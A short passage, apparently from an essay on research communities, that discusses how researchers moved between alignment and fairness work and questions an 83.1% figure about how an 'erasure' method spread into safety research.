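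Some people moved in the opposite direction, as Marks did by going from alignment research to the study of hiring discrimination.

Most of the people who brought erasure to safety research came from computational linguistics, and few came from the FAccT community. Several have published on both bias and interpretability, so a keyword search would probably label them as mixed. The 83.1% figure depends on assigning such people to one of the two communities, so it gives little idea of how this method spread.
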